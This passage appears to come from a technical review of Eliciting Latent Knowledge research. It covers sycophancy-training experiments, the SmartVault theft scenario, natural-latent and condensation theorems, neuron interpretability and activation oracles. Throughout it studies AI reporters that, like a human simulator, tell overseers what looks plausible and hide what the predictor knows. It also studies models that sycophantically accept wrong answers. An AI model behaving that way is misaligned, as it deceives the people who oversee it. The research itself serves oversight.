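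In their arithmetic experiment, a user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, which is wrong half the time, and the model must say whether it is correct. Each evaluator has a suggestibility s between 0.5 and 1.5. The model earns 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting it. Accepting a right answer earns 1 or s, whichever is larger, and rejecting it earns nothing. The prompt gives s as a percentage, from 33% to 100%, and the final test uses 0%. Harris and colleagues compared this with training without the label, and with training in which they shuffled the labels:

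| Training | Wrongly accepted answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Without a label, the basic reward does not distinguish an honest checker from one that agrees with everyone. The average value of s is 1, so accepting a wrong answer gets the same average reward as rejecting it. The label breaks this tie, but only six of the nine runs with correct labels learned to follow it. The other three remained sycophantic.

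The jump to a stricter evaluator was also smaller than it sounds. Whenever s was below 1, which was half the time, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward in training than accepting it, so the model had plenty of experience with evaluators who rewarded the truth. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at s = 0.25, inside the held-out range, which they could do only because they had the true answers.

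In a second experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles, with labels describing the slant, then asked it for unbiased articles. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the paired responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before either training.

ARC considered a similar idea in 2022, in which a reporter learns from increasingly careful evaluators and then extrapolates to an ideal one. ARC expected the reporter to learn how each kind of evaluator behaves. If the reporter were then asked about an evaluator that could never have produced training data, it might behave badly or assume that the label was an accident. Harris and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They argue that a model will probably take a description at least partly at face value, but say they are uncertain.

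### Tests without a human vocabulary

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, and the facts were ones people already have words for, which the models had learned from human text. Jayabahu could read the secret bit perfectly with a single linear classifier, so a faithful translator for that question is tiny. In ARC's counterexamples, a faithful translator takes more computation than simulating a person. The failures show that a reporter can go wrong even when honest translation is simple. The experiments don't show whether the successes would carry over to cases where honest translation takes much more computation. Most of the models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and far weaker than the best current systems.

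Christiano proposed an experiment that comes closer. Developers would take a model that predicts both English and French text and train it to answer questions in English about the grammar and literal meaning of French sentences. Then they would ask about tone, which the model had used to predict text but had never been trained to explain. He expected the kind of imitation ARC worries about to be a problem mainly for later systems, and thought a model of that time would more likely fail for ordinary reasons.

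His main concern about the test was that people often discuss the tone of French sentences honestly, so the training text would already contain examples of the right behaviour. He suggested using a system that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, and has never seen human commentary on the game. The system would have to explain its games in words it had learned elsewhere.

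## Conditions under which two world models must share concepts

ARC's argument about length allows a predictor to spread a human concept over its variables in any way. The main theoretical reply is that some concepts leave a predictor much less freedom. If a fact shows up in several parts of the world, any model that predicts those parts well must represent the fact in some form, so a translator for it exists and may be short.

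The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the term "natural abstraction hypothesis" for the idea that a wide variety of minds and machines converge on the same abstractions. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps what matters for prediction and discards the rest. A mouse running from a cat, for example, doesn't need to track the movement of each hair on the cat, because noise swamps such small effects before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, and would affect nearly anything else in its place.

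Wentworth and Lorell (2025) add in *Natural Latents* that babies learn words from a handful of examples. That is too little evidence to pick out a meaning from scratch, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word.

### What the hypothesis implies for the SmartVault

Wentworth has sketched how the hypothesis could help with ELK. Each frame of the forecast video is a variable, and the frames are correlated because they show the same diamond in the same vault. In principle, one can use the predictor's probabilities to compute, without labels, a summary that makes most frames approximately independent of one another once it is known. The summary would include the diamond's shape and position, the lighting, and rules of motion, such as how the diamond's position in two successive frames determines its position in the next.

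Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a simulated diamond in front of the camera. If the real diamond has a tiny scratch, seeing the scratch in an early frame normally lets you predict that it will appear in later frames. If the predictor's forecasts don't have this connection after the screen goes up, the later frames must show a different object. The owner could notice this without understanding the thief's plan.

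A recording of the real diamond would pass this check because it would show the scratch. It would miss only changes that happened after it was made, such as dust settling on the stone, so the check would have to test for those changes.

Wentworth also recognises that an efficient predictor might never compute what is behind the screen. The summary might still contain the rules of motion, which someone could run forward to find out where the diamond went. As with the falling dominoes, this requires extra simulation beyond reading off what the predictor has already computed.

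The calculation in the sketch also mixes the diamond, the wall and the lighting into one summary, and Wentworth did not yet have a way to separate them.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables, X₁ and X₂. They explain the pair with different latent variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. The theorem tells Alice when she can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. It involves two conditions:

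Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent mediates between two observables if they are independent once you know it. It is redundant if you can work it out from either observable alone. A natural latent meets both conditions. For example, in a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks give nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give you almost no further information about those in the other.

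Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice's is redundant across them, then Bob's determines Alice's. The exact version has a short proof. Because Bob's latent mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is fixed. Because Alice's latent is redundant, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so these must still always be equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

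The converse also holds if Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ and Bob's can be any latent that does the same. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing to explain between X₁ and X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. This is the redundancy condition, so only natural latents come with the guarantee.

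Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Let H(Λ | X) be the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing X, and let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still reveal about each other once Λ is known. If

I(X₁; X₂ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med and H(Λᴬ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε_red for both observables,

then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The two copies of ε_red come from two steps in the proof:

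H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ I(Λᴬ; X₁ | Λᴮ) + ε_red

I(Λᴬ; X₁ | Λᴮ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λᴮ) + ε_red ≤ ε_med + ε_red

The first step holds because X₁ leaves at most ε_red bits of Alice's latent unknown. The second step replaces Alice's latent with X₂, which also leaves at most ε_red bits of it unknown.

For a predictor, ε_med measures the predictive information missing from its state. Let X₁ be the video so far, X₂ the rest of the video, and Λᴮ the state the predictor has computed from X₁. Then I(X₁; X₂ | Λᴮ) is how many bits worse the best forecast of X₂ is when made from Λᴮ instead of X₁. The state of a nearly optimal predictor therefore meets the mediation condition, as causal states do.

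### Two thousand coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly determines this, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Since the flips are independent given the bias, the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, a third of that bound.

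To see what happens with different internal variables, suppose that Bob never thinks about bias and just remembers the first 1,000 flips. Alice thinks of the coin as having a bias that falls in one of several equal bands. From one batch, either of them can estimate the bias with a typical error of 1.3 percentage points, and estimates from the two batches typically differ by 1.8 points. The theorem gives these approximate results, in bits:

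| Alice's variable | Bits it contains | Unknown after one batch (ε_red) | Most that Bob's memory can leave unknown | Shared by the batches but not explained by Alice's variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side the coin favours | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| Bias in ten bands | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Bias in a hundred bands | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.01 |

Bob's memory determines which side the coin favours almost perfectly, although he has no variable for it. It determines which of the hundred bands the coin is in much less reliably, because 1,000 flips aren't enough to tell neighbouring bands apart. Alice's coarse variable is therefore easy to translate, but it leaves most of the connection between the batches unexplained. Her fine variable explains the connection but is hard to recover from Bob's memory. No number of bands satisfies both conditions exactly. With only ten flips in each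 batch, the typical error would be 12 points, and even the coarse variable would translate poorly.

An exact natural latent exists only if each observable fully determines some common quantity and the observables are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many systems have no natural latent, even to within a given error. Their bound also gets weaker as the number of observables grows, so they recommend grouping the data, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

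### From the theorem to a translator

The theorem shows that a map from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it does not limit the map's length or running time. The theorem would still apply if Bob encrypted his 1,000 flips.

However, the redundancy condition suggests a way to build the map. Bob forecasts X₂ from his state, and Alice applies her function f₂ to the forecast. In the exact case, every X₂ that is possible given Bob's state gives the same answer, so Alice can use any sample. The cipher doesn't prevent this if Bob can make forecasts, because he must then be able to use what he has stored. The whole program consists of f₂ and an instruction to run Bob's forecast, so its length does not grow with Bob's model.

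This is the kind of upper limit that ARC, in its argument about complexity, said nobody had. But the program is a human simulator, since f₂ depends only on the forecast. If the forecast video reliably reveals a fact, simulating a person who understands the video reports that fact faithfully. The theorem therefore guarantees a short translator in the cases where the owner could have relied on watching the forecast.

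A result about language models points to a translator that reads the network's internals instead. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that, under two conditions, the representation a model uses to predict the next token is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the underlying concepts. If one can undo the mixture, a very simple reporter is enough. The conditions are that the possible next tokens are varied enough and that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. The theorem therefore does not cover a theft that the context does not reveal.

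### Separating the diamond from the wall

Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, addresses the problem of the mixed summary. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The notebooks should be organized so that the clerk carries as little text as possible. If two answers rely on differential equations, that material should have its own notebook, because otherwise the clerk carries it twice.

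In the mathematical version, the questions become given variables and the notebooks become latents. Each latent has a scope, meaning the set of given variables it helps determine. For any set A of given variables, the score is the sum of the entropies of the latents whose scope overlaps A, counting only what each latent adds to those with wider scopes. The score is never lower than the entropy of the variables in A. A condensation is perfect if the score equals that entropy for every A.

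Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a small case. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic. There are four bits in total, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The cost of answering a question about the first two words, which together contain three bits, depends on where the topic is stored:

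| How the topic is stored | Bits read for words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 4 |
| Once, with all three words as its scope | 3 |
| Once, with only words 2 and 3 as its scope | 4 |

In the last row, word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, so the clerk reads the topic twice. Only the middle arrangement is perfect.

By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond. For any latent in one condensation, the group made up of that latent and all the latents of wider scope determines the matching group in the other, and vice versa. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case in which a single latent covers every variable. Redundancy also appears in the general case, since a perfect condensation requires that any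 one variable in a latent's scope be enough to determine the latent. The topic meets this requirement because a single word reveals it.

For the SmartVault, scopes could separate the lighting, which affects nearly every patch of the picture, from the diamond, which affects only a few. But Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, sees reasons to think that the colours at different points of a visual scene often won't have a nearly perfect condensation. The approximate theorem gives a one-to-one match only if the latents have clearly different scopes. The scopes of a tree's rough shape and a large branch's details overlap too much for that. In such cases a weaker result may hold, in which a few latents in one description jointly determine a latent in the other.

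Demski notes that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. The theory of condensation also measures only the amount of text, not the work needed to understand it. Like the theorem about natural latents, it therefore leaves open how long the translator would take to run.

Kirchner has computed the score for features taken from small language models. On synthetic data with a known structure, one standard method of extracting features got 86% of the way to the ideal score. The experiments did not test whether two descriptions that score well contain the same concepts, which is the part of the theory that would help with translation.

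### Translating without paired examples

Even if two models share their concepts, someone still has to find out which variable in one matches which variable in the other. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask when this is possible without any examples of correct translations. In their motivating case, sperm whales, nobody can supply a whale sentence with its English meaning, but people can judge whether an English sentence is something a whale might plausibly communicate.

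Their method considers a family of possible translators and picks the one whose output is most plausible overall. In their illustration, someone who knows no Welsh has three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which, and four English ones. "Siarc" appears twice in one Welsh sentence, and the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", so "siarc" means shark. The reader can then work out the words for salmon and herring from which animals eat which.

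Some ambiguities remain no matter how many sentences one collects. For example, if two groups of animals had the same pattern of eating and being eaten, a translator could not tell them apart. In Goldwasser and colleagues' random model of these feeding networks, such ambiguities become rarer as each animal has more connections. This suggests that a richer world model may be easier to translate.

A second model makes no assumptions about grammar. It supposes only that some fraction α of conceivable texts are nonsense in both languages, such as a report of having died three times tomorrow. The method rejects translators that turn ordinary messages into nonsense. If the correct translator is among M candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen one mistranslates at most this share of texts:

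(6/α) × max(1/m, 16/T) × ln(6M/δ)

Here m is the number of texts collected, and T measures how many different texts the source language contains. With translators of up to a million bits, α = 10% and 99% confidence, reaching an error rate of 1% takes about 4.2 billion texts from a language that contains at least 67 billion. That is about 60 times the 69 million labels that were enough for supervised learning in the earlier calculation. For translators of up to 10,000 bits, 42 million texts would be enough. The method therefore needs a translator that is short compared with the language, which is the point in dispute for ELK.

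In the SmartVault, the predictor's states would correspond to the whale sentences, and the human world model would judge which translations are plausible. This works well against some made-up dictionaries. For example, the map m from the four-state example would report that a stolen diamond reappears when a thief takes it, which people would find implausible.

It works badly against the human simulator, which is designed to give answers people find plausible. With the earlier made-up odds of 1,000 to 1 against tampering, a translator that correctly reports a hidden theft scores about 10 bits lower on plausibility than one that reports that the diamond is safe.

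Goldwasser and colleagues avoid part of this problem by focusing on translators that never give two texts the same translation. The human simulator breaks that rule, since it turns both REAL′ and FAKE′ into REAL. But a faithful translator would break it too, because it discards whatever people have no concept for. And a dishonest translator could obey the rule by always describing a safe diamond, with slightly different dust on it each time.

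Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility that two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural, and they do not claim that plausibility proves a translation correct. The limits they derive also do not account for the computation needed to find the best translator.

### Objections to natural abstractions

Before the 2025 theorem, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work and found several gaps. The existing theorems dealt with infinite limits, while real abstractions summarise finite systems. There was little experimental evidence, and the definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables.

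Wentworth largely agreed with the criticism about infinite limits, and the error terms in the 2025 theorem address it. On the choice of variables, Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division because things mostly affect what is near them, so it would make no sense to treat a mixture of five widely separated patches of space as one variable. A reviewer answered that physicists reasonably describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes particles that are far apart.

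The 2025 theorem does not resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe. In the coin example, if the second observable is a single flip and the first is all the others, the single flip leaves 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about which side the coin favours. The variable that translated almost perfectly before is then far from redundant. This objection is less serious for ELK than for the hypothesis in general, because the predictor and the owner use the same frames from the same camera.

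One reader of the review pointed out that some ordinary concepts do not look redundant. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are lying on the floor, there are three things there, but you cannot learn that from any one of them alone. One could instead look for "three" across many groups of objects, though it isn't obvious that this captures the concept.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that systems share abstractions mostly because they have similar senses, environments, limits on memory and computation, and goals. In one example, two agents play a game in which they can turn each pixel of a 6-by-6 grid black or white. One agent scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a white rim and a black centre. If both must keep their programs short, the first will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre". An agent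 with plenty of memory could instead store a separate instruction for every pixel and use none of these concepts.

Wentworth replied that the hypothesis concerns systems with general capabilities. Narrow systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, but if highly capable systems in the same environment failed to converge on the same abstractions because their goals differed, the hypothesis would be false. Differences in senses matter less as systems become more capable. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once science was advanced enough. Wentworth also accepted that a system could get the right answers without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, though this would take an enormous amount of computation.

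That concession matters for ELK because a very large predictor can most easily do without an abstraction. Translation would still be possible, since the theorem concerns what Bob's latent determines, and even a predictor that stored only raw pixels would determine every natural latent over them. But the reporter would have to compute the concept itself. Wentworth and Lorell's unproven intuition is that systems with limited room for passing information along will represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates.

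### Whether "the diamond is in the room" qualifies

In ordinary episodes, the diamond meets the conditions well. Nearly every frame shows whether the diamond is on the pedestal, so this fact is redundant between the earlier and later parts of a video. The predictor's state mediates between those parts if its forecasts are good. The owner cannot forecast every pixel as well as the predictor, but the theorem allows the two to agree on only some observables, such as whether a frame shows a diamond.

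A theft behind a recording breaks the redundancy condition, because the later frames look the same whether or not the diamond is there. The approximate theorem does not help, since its error terms are averages and hidden thefts are rare. Suppose one occurs in every 10,000 episodes and neither part of the video reveals it. The remaining uncertainty about the diamond is only H(0.0001), or about 0.0015 bits. For a predictor with perfect mediation, the theorem guarantees that its state leaves at most 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. A predictor with no information about hidden thefts would satisfy this guarantee.

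The agreement condition fails as well. In Christiano and colleagues' example of an innocent-looking property that helps to corrupt the camera, people gave the diamond a 2% chance of looking safe and the predictor gave it 50%. The theorem doesn't apply when the two disagree like this. People and the predictor are least likely to agree about plans whose effects people fail to predict, and the owner needs a reporter most for those plans.

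Forecasting extra observations, such as the jeweller's reports, can restore redundancy, but then the owner could also read the fact from the forecasts. ARC's worst case, a plan that fools every sensor people have, violates redundancy by design.

The theorem is also compatible with ARC's Game of Life example, in which the faithful translator needs a table of enormous cell patterns. As long as the counts of live cells indicate which object is present, a short translator can predict the counts and interpret them as a human would. A translator needs the table only for boards where the counts are misleading.

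If the broader hypothesis holds, a predictor might learn a single variable for the diamond from ordinary episodes, because that is the most efficient way to forecast them. It might then keep using that variable when the camera is compromised, since a diamond follows the same rules of motion whether or not anyone is filming it. The owner could locate the variable in episodes that everyone understands and read it during a hidden theft. The theorem does not guarantee that this would work, because it does not cover whether a variable keeps its meaning outside the situations on which both agents agree. That depends on how trained networks represent things.

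## How far the concepts of current AI systems differ from ours

Researchers have tried to read the concepts of trained networks with translators of very different sizes. The smallest is the address of a single neuron, which takes 20 bits in a network with a million neurons. A linear probe needs a weight for every number in an activation, so a probe for 4,000 numbers takes 32,000 bits at 8 bits per weight. The largest are language models with billions of parameters, which take activations as input and output answers in sentences.

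These sizes matter for ARC's argument about length. In the invented example from earlier, the human simulator takes a million bits and the owner needs 1,000 concepts. A thousand single neurons would take only 20,000 bits, but a thousand linear probes would take 32 million. If the owner has only one question, even a linear probe, at 32,000 bits, is much shorter than the simulator.

Larger translators are also weaker evidence, because they can supply answers of their own, as Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because of a statistical error, parts of its brain seemed to respond to social emotions. Probes and even causal tests can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with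 random parameters.

### What single neurons represent

Each neuron in the middle of a language model's layers computes one number, then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by that number, to the model's activations. For years most researchers thought neurons were the wrong place to look for concepts. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons assigns unrelated concepts to the same neurons, more or less arbitrarily. That would be bad for translation, because an arbitrary assignment has no short description. In 2023, an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

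Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix meanings started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

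A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. The researchers gave an AI system the description of a neuron and had it predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. They also switched neurons off and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The descriptions were most precise when a neuron fired strongly, which is also when the model depended on it most.

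In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the activations instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

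Facts are spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons can control one grammatical behaviour. Listing 100 neurons takes 2,000 bits. In the invented example, the simulator became shorter than the translator at 1,000 bits per concept. That example is too rough to settle anything, but the comparison shows that a concept can be readable neuron by neuron and still take a fair number of bits to locate.

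Most of this work looks for the meaning of a given neuron, but the SmartVault's owner needs to find where the predictor represents a given meaning. Even if 90% of neurons have one clear meaning, there may be no neuron that specifically represents the diamond being in the room. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, started from a meaning by choosing neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

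The unexplained neurons could also matter more than their small share suggests. If each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, a network with a million neurons has two million cases, and 2–4% of them is 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained cases.

### Whether larger networks are harder to read

ARC's argument is about what happens as models grow, so the trend with size matters more than the figures for one model. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In the small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A translator for "car" might therefore have to list more neurons as the network grows, unless a later neuron combines them. This would be an example of ARC's second premise, though the added complexity would follow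 distinctions that people understand.

Tigges and colleagues had found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model's specialised groups of neurons raised its loss by only 2.9%. A pseudonymous reply, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell with size, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. The number of neurons still rose, from about 14,000 to 286,000. The sizes below are the models' parameter counts, in millions (M) or billions (B):

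| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100-fold | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23-fold | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than model size. This is mildly encouraging, though it sets no upper limit on the number needed. The count covers everything the model does with a token, so we can't tell from it how many neurons represent a given human concept.

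All of these models are open. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings apply to their unpublished architectures, though some of the findings probably do.

### Agreement between networks

If separate networks arrive at similar representations, the cause is probably something in the world or in their training data, and it may have shaped human concepts too. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared image models with language models, using about a thousand pictures and their captions. For each captioned picture, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many matched.

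Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. This means that on average about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Agreement on a thousand varied pictures can also be coarse. In any sensible model, a spaniel's nearest neighbours are likely to be other dogs. With a million pictures, those neighbours might all be spaniels, and the models would have to match on much finer differences.

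Fabian Gröger and colleagues re-examined the hypothesis in 2026 and found that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

A working translator is stronger evidence than a similarity score. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained translators between text-embedding models, which turn a document into a single list of numbers. They had no documents embedded by both models, so they trained small neural networks to produce output that looked typical of the second model, preserved the distances between documents, and could be translated back. In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means they point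 in exactly the same direction. The method could also match more than 8,000 shuffled documents without an error.

So translators exist between some alien-looking sets of variables, and training can find them without labels, much as Goldwasser and colleagues hoped to do with whales. But both embedding models had learned from human writing, so their concepts have a common source. Averages can also hide rare errors, as in the theorem about natural latents. If a translator reversed the meaning of one state in 10,000 and got everything else right, its average cosine similarity would fall by at most 0.0002.

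### Comparisons with people and brains

Two networks can match each other and still differ from people. In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared image models with human judgments, including which of three objects is the odd one out. Making the models larger had essentially no effect on how well they matched those judgments, while the training data and objective mattered much more. The models represented food and animals well but did poorly with royal and sports-related objects.

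Translation can be easy even when similarity is low. Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a linear transformation from one set of human judgments, and it substantially improved the models' agreement with two other sets. Much of the human structure was therefore already in the models, and a fairly simple map could bring it out.

The same year, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that as image models became more accurate, they at first got better at predicting activity in the part of a monkey's visual cortex that responds to objects, but then got worse. As their predictions worsened, the models relied increasingly on different visual features from those the cortex uses. This fits the idea that concepts become alien beyond a certain level of skill. However, a model trained to label photographs can use any feature that separates the labels, and image models often rely on texture where people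 use shape. A model that has to predict how objects move might have less freedom in which features it uses.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that how far an AI's concepts differ from ours depends on the kind of concept. Concepts of dogs and chairs will probably stay recognisable, because there may be no better way to identify what people call a dog than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien, since people keep replacing their own with more useful ones. An advanced system may also invent concepts for particular tasks, as people invented pawns for chess. On this view, the predictor's concept of a diamond might be easy to translate even if its concepts for the theft were not.

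### Concepts from superhuman chess

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, is a useful test because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2022 that linear probes could read many human chess concepts from its network. Human concepts can therefore be simple to find even in a system that taught itself and plays better than any person. But AlphaZero and human players share a board, pieces and goal, and some of the concepts, such as which side has more material, take only a short calculation from the position.

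Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They represented each concept as a direction v in the network's activations, chosen to use as few of the numbers as possible while satisfying

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is an activation from a position where the concept applies, and z⁻ is one from a position where it does not. To find concepts related to planning, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines from its search. They kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that seemed new compared with human games.

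Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. Practice or luck may explain some of the improvement, especially with so few players. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least part of an alien concept from examples, even when nobody can define it in words.

The result gives some support to Christiano and colleagues' hope that people could learn from a better world model. But the case is favourable, because the students were among the best players in the world and AlphaZero's moves supplied the correct answers. The SmartVault's owner lacks such answers for intricate plans.

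### Models that answer questions about activations

Several groups have trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The answering model is usually a copy of the model under study, modified to accept activations in place of some of the words in its prompt. This setup resembles ARC's reporter and can fail in a similar way. The activations contain much information about the prompt that produced them, so the answering model may recover that prompt and answer from its own knowledge.

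In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained reader for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% accuracy, the same as the ordinary model given only the text. For Ministral 8B, the reader scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. The researchers also trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the reader's in most categories.

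Those questions cannot distinguish reading from guessing, so Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people with invented attributes. The readers scored zero on all six attributes, which included country and favourite food. In another version, the researchers used ordinary attributes but shuffled them among the people, so that a name was no longer a clue to the answer. Given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the readers reported the original, stereotypical attributes more accurately than the shuffled ones.

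The researchers then reversed the arrangement, teaching invented facts to the reader but not the target. A faithful reader would have had nothing to report, yet one trained reader named the invented favourite food 45% of the time. There were at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain some of this, but the reader was evidently using its own knowledge, just as a human simulator uses a human's.

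Anthropic and its collaborators improved Activation Oracles by training them on about a million more varied examples. In training, the oracles answered questions about hidden instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words before or after those that produced the activations. The researchers then tested them on people whose attributes had been shuffled, using prompts that contained only a name. Oracles for the open models were about 14% accurate, up from 5% without this training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never learned these facts, so the improvement suggests that they were reading something from the activations.

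In the Taboo experiment, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 hours of graphics processor time. That is a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train the model itself, so this kind of reporter would easily meet ARC's limit on extra computation, but it is often wrong.

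An activation oracle also gives no reliable warning when it is wrong. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an oracle for its confidence produced no useful signal. Scoring each answer on a list of possibilities worked better, as did drawing twenty answers and checking how often they agreed. The SmartVault's owner could use such a list, since the diamond is either there or gone, but could calibrate the scores only on cases with known answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training in four ways to reduce vagueness and invented details. The oracles became easier to use, but their capabilities improved only marginally.

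### Descriptions that have to reconstruct the activation

Training on questions requires answers that somebody already knows. Natural language autoencoders avoid this requirement by using two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the first model when the second succeeds. Many entrants in ARC's contest had proposed rewarding reporters in the same way.

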